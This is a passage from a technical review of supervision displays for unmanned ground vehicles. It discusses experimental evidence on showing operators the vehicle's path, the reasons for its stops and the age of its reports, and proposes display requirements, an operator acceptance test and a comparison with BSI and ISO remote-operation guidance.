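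Wright and colleagues blame the third group's poorer results on ambiguity. Participants could see that a report was an hour old but not whether that was too old, and they may have deferred to the agent because they could not interpret the figure. Leaving out the age of information can also confuse operators, as it did several participants in the Chalmers experiment who did not know how old the drone's picture was. An age is useful when the operator has another time to compare it with. An operator who reads "Fog reported 60 minutes ago, cleared 10 minutes ago" knows that the fog report is out of date, but would have to guess from "1 hour" alone.

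The second experiment, with another 60 people, had a different result. The map showed hazards on the suggested route as well as the original one, and the agent's longer reasons covered both routes and explained how it had weighed each hazard. Participants accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions when the agent gave no reason, 0.90 when it gave a reason and 1.50 when it gave a reason and the report's age. None of these differences was significant.

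The most striking change is that wrong acceptances in the groups given no reasons fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in the second. The agent gave both groups equally little information, and the main difference was that the second group could see what lay on the alternative route. The comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment because the groups were different people. For a UGV operator, a better view of the ground beside the track might do as much to expose a bad detour as an explanation of why the software chose it.

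The longer reasons also did not work equally well for everyone. According to the 2018 review, when the agent gave reasons in the second experiment, people who described themselves as less prone to complacency performed better than those who described themselves as more prone. Without reasons, the two groups performed equally well.

### Drawing the path on the picture

A planned-path overlay draws the vehicle's intended route over the camera view. It may be most useful in a silent failure, when the software doesn't detect its own mistake and so doesn't request help. An operator who sees the route run through a fallen tree trunk can stop the vehicle before it moves.

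The best direct evidence comes from drivers, not remote operators. In an online experiment, 394 licensed drivers in Australia looked at photographs of traffic as seen from inside a self-driving car. Each photograph showed the car's intended path, drawn as a head-up display would project it onto the driver's view of the road. Some paths were safe, and others led into an accident that the car had not predicted. In 87 per cent of cases, the drivers correctly decided whether a human should intervene.

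Every photograph included the path, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done without it. Guessing would be right half the time if safe and unsafe paths were equally common, but some drivers might have recognised a dangerous scene without the overlay. The test also leaves out much of an operator's difficulty, since nothing in a photograph moves and the question prompts people to look for a problem.

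An accuracy of 87 per cent could still produce many unnecessary interventions. If the operator were equally accurate on safe and unsafe paths, and 10 of 1,000 planned manoeuvres were unsafe, the operator would catch about 9 of the 10 but would also stop about 129 of the 990 safe ones. About 14 in every 15 interventions would be unnecessary. The overlay might still be worth having if a stop takes a few seconds and a missed failure destroys the vehicle.

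Half of the experiment tested a second aid, boxes marking the road users that the car had recognised. A pedestrian without a box would be one the car had missed. The boxes had no significant effect, possibly because the path alone made the danger clear. They might be more useful when a vehicle has stopped and no path is displayed, because a box round a clump of grass, for example, would show the operator that the software had mistaken it for an obstacle.

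An overlay on a UGV's forward camera can show only the part of the path that is within the camera's view, a limit that the photographs did not test. If the view is 60 degrees wide, it reaches only 30 degrees to each side. When a detour leaves the track at a sharper angle, the operator sees only a short line pointing towards the edge of the screen. An overhead map would show the whole path, but it may not show the stump or soft bank that makes the path a bad one. The operator needs both views for a sharp turn, and a second camera if the ground to the side matters.

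### Time and attention

Most of the Army experiments found no significant increase in workload from added transparency. But with 15 or 20 people per group, they could have missed a modest increase, and they usually measured workload with a questionnaire afterwards. Results elsewhere are mixed. In one study of automated target classification, cited in the 2018 review, information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty improved people's decisions but slowed them down and increased their workload.

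Participants took about 7 to 8 seconds to correctly reject a wrong suggestion in the first convoy experiment and 11 to 13 seconds in the second, when they had more to take in. The simulation paused while they decided, so the delay did no harm. A UGV that kept moving at 5 metres per second would cover another 15 to 20 metres in the extra time. A detailed explanation therefore suits a halted vehicle better than one about to turn.

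Conversation with a robot can also take up attention. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, had 32 people watch a simulated street while a robot searched a building. Whenever someone entered the area, the robot displayed its assessment of the person and asked the participant to confirm or correct it. The exchange ended there for one group, while for the other the robot then reviewed the answer and reported whether it agreed.

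The researchers call these two styles "directive" and "nondirective". The style did not affect people's trust in the robot or their awareness of what it was doing. But people who received the extra replies correctly identified fewer of the passers-by and took longer to do so, mainly when the street was busy. They also blinked for longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental workload, although overall scores on the workload questionnaire did not differ.

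The two styles also differed in the number of messages, so tone may have had no effect on the result. Wright and colleagues suggest that the additional feedback could be responsible. For a UGV operator, a reply is worth reading if it changes what will happen next, as "Path rejected, cyclist ahead" does. Messages that confirm every correction mostly compete with the video for the operator's attention.

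### When the display is wrong

A display that accurately shows a mistake the software has made is often useful. If the screen shows "obstacle ahead" over a patch of grass, the label is wrong about the track but correctly explains why the vehicle has stopped, so an operator who recognises the grass can correct the error. A display that misreports what the software is doing is more dangerous, because it gives the operator a false explanation that may look sensible. The display that Kenny and colleagues linked to a real car's planner helped to correct a safety driver's beliefs, although its labels had often been wrong in earlier tests.

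An unreliable message can make an operator overconfident, as the halt in the tall grass shows. The message "obstacle ahead" raised the probability that the software had misread the grass from 46 to 95 per cent, because the message rarely appeared for any other reason. If it also appeared in 30 per cent of halts caused by replanning or a fault, the probability should rise only to 72 per cent. An operator who did not know about these false messages would still be 95 per cent sure that the software had misread the grass, and would be wrong 28 per cent of the time.

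Written summaries of a scene share this weakness. They suit a poor data link because a sentence of 100 characters needs only about 800 bits, which a link carrying 800 kilobits per second could send in a thousandth of a second. But if the summary comes from the same perception software that drives the vehicle, it will repeat that software's mistakes. When the vehicle stops at the grass, the operator might take "Track blocked by low obstacle" as a second piece of evidence for stopping, although it comes from the same error. A single still picture of the spot, sent with the sentence, would let the operator check it.

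### More trust without better judgement

Explanations can also make people trust a robot more even when its performance has not improved. The 2022 report on communication styles describes an earlier experiment with two equally reliable robots. Operators rated the one that disclosed its predictions and uncertainty as more trustworthy and more humanlike than the one that disclosed only its reasoning and its view of the surroundings. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since a robot that reports its uncertainty is easier to supervise, but the ratings cannot separate that benefit from the good impression a robot makes by communicating more.

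In the first convoy experiment, the group that caught the most bad suggestions gave the agent the lowest average trust rating. The group that also saw the age of each report gave the highest rating, but accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions as the group that saw only the reason. A designer who had collected only the questionnaires would have chosen the display with the report's age.

People also tend to like explanations that state a purpose, as Gyevnar and colleagues found with driverless cars. But "Stopping to protect the load" would fit almost any halt, so the operator cannot use it to tell one cause from another. "Left wheel slipping, 80 per cent" is less pleasant to read but much easier to check.

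### Which display answers which question?

No single display shows every part of a vehicle's intent, and the most useful one depends on what the operator is trying to find out.

| The operator's question | Display that answers it | What the operator still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it going? (goal) | Destination and task, marked on the map | Whether the vehicle can get there |
| What will it do next? (manoeuvre) | A short line of text, such as "reversing" | Exactly where it will go |
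| Which way will it go? (path) | A line on both the video and the map | Why it chose that way, and whether the ground is firm |
| Why is it doing this? (reason) | The specific cause in words, with the spot marked on the picture | Whether the sensors are right |
| Will it succeed? (outcome) | A predicted result with its main uncertainty | Whether past predictions of this kind came true |

The evidence for these pairings is uneven. Showing reasons has the strongest support, because in the first convoy experiment it changed what people did when the software was wrong. The support for path overlays comes from still photographs, and the support for predictions comes mostly from students choosing between plans on a map. No operator in these experiments watched live video from an off-road vehicle.

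On the forest track, the operator first needs to know why the vehicle stopped in order to decide whether to wait or intervene. Once the screen shows that the water may be too deep and the software is planning a detour, the operator can let it finish. The path becomes more important when it appears on the screen, because the operator then has to judge whether the vehicle will fit between the trees. If the prediction marks the slope of the right bank as uncertain, the operator also knows to check that bank before letting the vehicle proceed.

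## What should a supervision system for unmanned ground vehicles be required to show?

A supervision system has to show enough of the vehicle's intent for the operator to decide whether to intervene, and show it early enough for the intervention to work. Designers should base how much to show on the decisions the operator has to make. A screen showing all the software's information would take too long to read.

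### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from interdependence, the relationships through which partners in a shared task make up for what each lacks or help each other do better. They argue that these relationships need three things:

- Observability: each partner makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and surroundings, visible to the other.
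- Predictability: each acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions. On the forest track, the operator needs to see that the software has rated the water too deep, and needs a way to tell the software that another vehicle drove through it an hour ago.

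Johnson and colleagues find the same needs in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists working remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, did not always know why it had made a decision, and had no authority over some actions that only the robot could perform. With better video alone, they could have seen the robot's mistakes but not prevented them.

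The operator needs time to intervene as much as the authority to do so. Suppose a UGV is moving at 5 metres per second when a new planned path appears on the operator's screen, half a second late. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice it and 3.6 seconds to decide, the average in the Chalmers experiment, and the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. By then the vehicle has travelled 31.5 metres, and braking at 2 metres per second squared adds another 6. If the path appeared only 20 metres before a soft bank, the operator could not stop the vehicle in time, even after reading its intent correctly. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle would travel less than 7 metres in total before stopping. Slowing down before leaving the track may therefore help the operator more than any improvement to the screen.

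Operators also need to know how long they have to answer. Johnson and colleagues build on a robot that Fong described in 2001. It asked its operator questions such as "Can I drive through?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time. An operator who does not know the deadline may still be studying the picture when the vehicle sets off.

Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide sufficient observability, not the maximum. Their method is a table that lists each subtask, the abilities it requires, how well each partner can do it alone, and how much the other could help. On the forest track, one subtask would be judging the depth of the puddle. The vehicle's laser scanner may be unable to measure it, but an operator who saw fresh tyre marks leaving the water could improve the estimate. The display therefore needs a clear picture of the far bank, which a designer who started from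 a list of available sensor data might have left out. If the operator could not improve the estimate, the vehicle should take the detour without requesting input.

### Eight requirements

The thresholds below are suggested starting values for a supply vehicle, which a buyer should adjust after trials.

| What the operator must be able to see | Test | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path and next manoeuvre | Before the vehicle turns, operators pick the true path from four candidates in 9 of 10 runs | Lines cover part of the picture | Experiment, using still photographs |
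| Specific reason for any stop | Operators name the logged cause in 8 of 10 stops that look alike on video | 2 to 3 seconds of reading | Experiment |
| What the vehicle has detected on its path, and how sure it is | Of detections marked 90% certain, 85 to 95% are correct | Clutter | Experiment, with mixed results |
| Age of the picture | When testers add a known delay, the displayed age is right to within 0.1 seconds | Synchronised clocks | Reasoned from the task |
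| A request for help when the software is unsure | The request appears within 2 seconds of the software logging the problem | False alarms | Experiment |
| A lost link, as distinct from silence | The screen reports a cut link within 2 seconds | A short signal several times a second | Reasoned from the task |
| What the vehicle will do after each possible answer, or after none | Operators state the consequence correctly in 19 of 20 questions | Slower answers | Inferred from an incident |
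| A recap after time spent on another vehicle | Within 10 seconds, operators name the task, the last manoeuvre and the reason for it | 10 seconds at each switch | Reasoned from the task |

The path comes first because an operator must see a bad manoeuvre coming to prevent it, and a forward camera shows a turn only after it has begun. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts on remotely operated road vehicles to rate 57 display items from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). The four experts who considered remote assistance gave the predicted path an average of 1.75 for when the operator is helping, but only 0.5 for when the car is driving itself. They were imagining an operator who helps after the car reports a problem. An operator expected to catch mistakes that a UGV does not detect needs to see the path while the vehicle is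 still driving itself.

Wolf and Diermeyer asked the same four experts only about items that stay on the screen permanently, so the ratings of 0.5 for explanations and 0.75 for confidence scores are weaker evidence against the second and third requirements than they seem. The experts were not asked about a reason that appears when the vehicle stops and disappears when it moves off, and the convoy experiments showed that reasons can change what people do when the software is wrong. The display should also mark detected objects only when they affect the planned path, because a box round every tree would make the relevant one hard to spot.

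The age of a picture matters because the vehicle has moved since the camera took it. VALU3S's *Transmission line latency*, from a European project on testing automated systems, allows a 200-millisecond delay in the video from a tow truck with a top speed of 5 km/h. The truck can travel 28 centimetres in that time. A UGV moving at 5 metres per second covers the same distance in 56 milliseconds, and the typical delays reported by the robotaxi companies were all longer than that. The screen should therefore show the distance moved in metres as well as the delay, for instance by drawing the vehicle's estimated current position on the map. A still picture from a drone needs its own time stamp to avoid the confusion that arose in the Chalmers experiment.

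The vehicle can send a short "heartbeat" signal even when it has nothing to report, so that the operator can tell silence from a lost link. One of VALU3S's tests sends a heartbeat at least every 500 milliseconds, without video or commands, and checks that the connection stays open. If a link loses 30 per cent of signals at random and the vehicle sends two a second, an alarm set to three misses in a row will go off about twice a minute, which is too often to be useful. With five signals a second, the alarm could be set to ten misses, still report a lost link within 2 seconds, and go off falsely less than twice a day. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which would make false alarms more common. The planning software should generate the heartbeat, because if the radio does, the vehicle will still appear healthy after its planner has crashed.

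A request for help covers cases where the software detects that the vehicle is in difficulty. Silence, which Bogg and Birrell recommend instead, would not work on an unreliable link. Operators would learn to ignore requests if there were too many, so testers should record how many were unnecessary. Testers should also count the vehicles that got stuck without sending one, since the 2-second test measures only how quickly a request arrives.

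The system should show what the vehicle will do after each answer, because in the Austin case the remote agent may not have known that a "No" would send the robotaxi past the school bus. One incident is weak evidence, but the change is easy to make. At the patch of tall grass, the buttons could read "Clear: drive over it now" and "Blocked: back up and replan", with a countdown marked "No answer: detour in 30 seconds".

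When an operator returns from another vehicle, a recap could show the last minute's driving as a line on the map, the latest reason for the vehicle's behaviour, and five still pictures. At 20 kilobytes each, the pictures would take one second to send over an 800-kilobit-per-second link. If the control centre has been receiving video all along, it can take the pictures from that video without using the link.

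Most of these items need little bandwidth. A path of 20 points sent five times a second takes about 3 kilobits per second, the heartbeat about 4, and ten labelled objects about 8. Even if packet headers and error correction double the total, it is about 4 per cent of an 800-kilobit video stream. The operator's attention is more limited, so the screen should change with the operator's task. Wolf and Diermeyer tested this idea with 36 people who guided a car through a series of street photographs by clicking on the road. They took 77 seconds on average with the full display and 65 with one that showed fewer items while the car drove itself. They rated the full display's usability at 69 out of 100 and the reduced display's at 77. However, everyone used the reduced display second, in the same street, so practice could explain the faster times.

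### An acceptance test

A buyer needs to know whether operators understand the vehicle, which a checklist of display features cannot establish. The following test measures it directly.

1. Testers record the vehicle on the kind of ground where it will work. They keep the software's log and a recording of the operator's screen. Both are necessary because, as Shi and colleagues point out, software in the control centre may alter the vehicle's data before displaying it, and the operator's input before sending it.
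2. They choose 60 clips, 20 of them from runs in which the vehicle turned out to need help. In eight of the 60, they falsify the display.
3. Twenty-four trained operators who have not seen the runs watch the clips at the real workstation, with other vehicles on the screen. Each clip stops without warning and the screen goes blank.
4. The operator names the next manoeuvre, sketches the path on a map and picks the reason from a list that includes "cannot tell". For each answer, they give the probability that it is right. They then choose to wait, ask the vehicle for more information or intervene.
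5. Testers score the answers against the log. A path counts as correct if it passes every obstacle on the right side.

For each clip, half the operators should have the full display and half only the video, in random order, and nobody should see the same clip twice. The difference between the two halves shows what the display adds.

The probabilities show whether operators know when they are likely to be wrong. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − r)², where p is the stated probability and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. An operator who is right 60 per cent of the time but always claims to be 90 per cent sure scores 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent. Stating 60 per cent for the same answers would improve the score to 0.24. A display that raises accuracy slightly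 and confidence a lot could therefore fail this part of the test.

In the runs with a false display, testers might leave the reason for the previous stop on the screen, draw the path to the left of a tree when the vehicle is about to pass on the right, or freeze the picture while the speed reading continues. Each falsified clip should contain something that contradicts the display, because no operator can detect a false message that agrees with everything else. The test should also include ordinary clips in which the display accurately reports a mistake by the software, such as grass marked as an obstacle. The operator should then give "obstacle detected" as the vehicle's reason and also recognise that the ground is clear, because an operator who only repeats the label understands why the vehicle stopped but would leave it there.

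Testers have to correct the intervention figures for how often vehicles need help in the field. If an operator intervenes in 80 per cent of the test clips where the vehicle needed help and 10 per cent of the others, 4 of the operator's 20 interventions are unnecessary. If only one halt in ten needs help in the field, the same rates would make 9 out of every 17 interventions unnecessary. Operators may also become more cautious about intervening in the field once they notice that trouble is rarer, or stop checking altogether.

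Testers need many trials to show that operators reliably catch mistakes that would destroy the vehicle, even if the operators miss none. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss a dangerous plan less than 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 independent trials with no misses. Several trials by one person are not fully independent, so testers who use the same operator more than once need more than 59.

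Testing directability requires a live trial on a closed course, because the operator's actions cannot change a recorded clip. Testers could make the software plan a path into a marked strip of harmless ground and record whether the operator stops the vehicle before it reaches the strip.

### What current guidance covers

The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes two companion guides on remote operation. *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (Flex 1886, last revised in September 2024) covers perception, communication and vehicle control on public roads and in other public spaces. It recommends what information to give operators and offers a framework for the systems part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (Flex 1887, revised in January 2025) covers how to select and train operators, assess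 and maintain their competence, and design their workstations. It applies to development testing and advanced trials on roads. According to Highways News' *Coventry University researchers at the forefront of new standard*, Birrell and Bogg were among the Coventry researchers who contributed to the first version.

Both are guides, so their recommendations are not binding. The international standard ISO 7856, *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), goes further by setting requirements, but only for driverless passenger and goods vehicles that follow predefined routes at up to 32 km/h. It requires the system to inform the operator about the state of the vehicle, its driving software, its surroundings, its passengers and the communication link. Clocks in the vehicle and the control centre must agree to within 0.05 seconds, which would make it possible to calculate picture age accurately. The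 standard also defines a "request for information", which alerts the operator that the vehicle needs advice, and sets out scenario tests for assistance and for remote driving.

ISO limits remote driving to 60 seconds at no more than 6 km/h. The vehicle must keep checking the link and stop if the link falls below the required performance. An army could adopt most of these rules for a supply vehicle, but it might not want the one about stopping, because a vehicle that stops wherever an enemy jams its radio is easy to find.

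The US defence department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army laboratory's work for CaTE with 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing. The systems were mainly armed drones and armed four-legged robots. The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones did not reflect the stakes of combat. In their analysis, the items fell into four groups that did not fit together as a measure of trust should, and the researchers concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly.

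That is a useful warning for anyone who would accept a supervision system because soldiers report trusting it. The laboratory also measured performance and reliance in a virtual environment with 26 soldiers, which is closer to what a buyer of supply vehicles needs. But the paper is about measuring trust and doesn't set requirements for what a screen should show. BSI and ISO give more guidance on that, for vehicles on roads and fixed routes. A buyer of off-road UGVs would have to combine this guidance with the trust research and add tests for soft ground, slopes and jammed links.

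### Training, a better display or a vehicle that needs less reading

Training is the quickest remedy because it works with vehicles already in service and needs no new software. In Jiang and colleagues' study, experienced people intervened later and more effectively than novices. Trained operators can also respond to situations that designers did not foresee, including a failed display.

However, training cannot make up for information missing from the screen. If stops to await an order look just like stops after losing position and are three times as common, even an experienced operator will misread one stop in four. A status line would show the reason for each stop. Operators also need retraining after each major software update, because it can change how long the vehicle pauses or what it avoids.

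Changing the interface gives novices and experts the missing evidence directly. But the display takes up attention, and the software can report only what it represents. If it has classified a ditch as a shadow, even an accurate report of its reasons will not mention a ditch. Operators therefore still need training in the situations where the software tends to be wrong, which the acceptance test can help identify.

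The third option is to give the operator less to interpret. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the aim of "meaningful human control" over military robots assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. They would move towards mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and a subordinate chooses how to carry out the order. A supply vehicle's order might be to reach the clearing by 14:00, stay within 30 metres of the track, avoid water deeper than 40 centimetres and turn back if it loses two hours. The operator would then watch for a breach of those limits instead of interpreting every pause.

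But mission command depends on trust in the subordinate's competence at the assigned task and on a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A limit also protects the vehicle only if the software can tell when the vehicle has reached it. For example, an order to avoid deep water does not help if the software misjudges the depth.

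A more modest change to the vehicle would help with less risk. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 halts were harmless. If the software could avoid 60 of those by planning while the vehicle moved slowly, 40 halts would remain, 10 of which would need help. That is one in four instead of one in ten, without any change to the screen or operator training. Engineers would have to check that the 60 halts had disappeared because the vehicle planned sooner, not because it had become more likely to drive into puddles.

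For a new vehicle, it makes sense to remove needless halts first, then display the vehicle's plan and the reason for any remaining halt, and finally train operators on the mistakes that still appear in the acceptance test. An army with vehicles already in the field may have to start with training, but it should not expect training to help operators tell apart causes of a halt that look identical on the screen.
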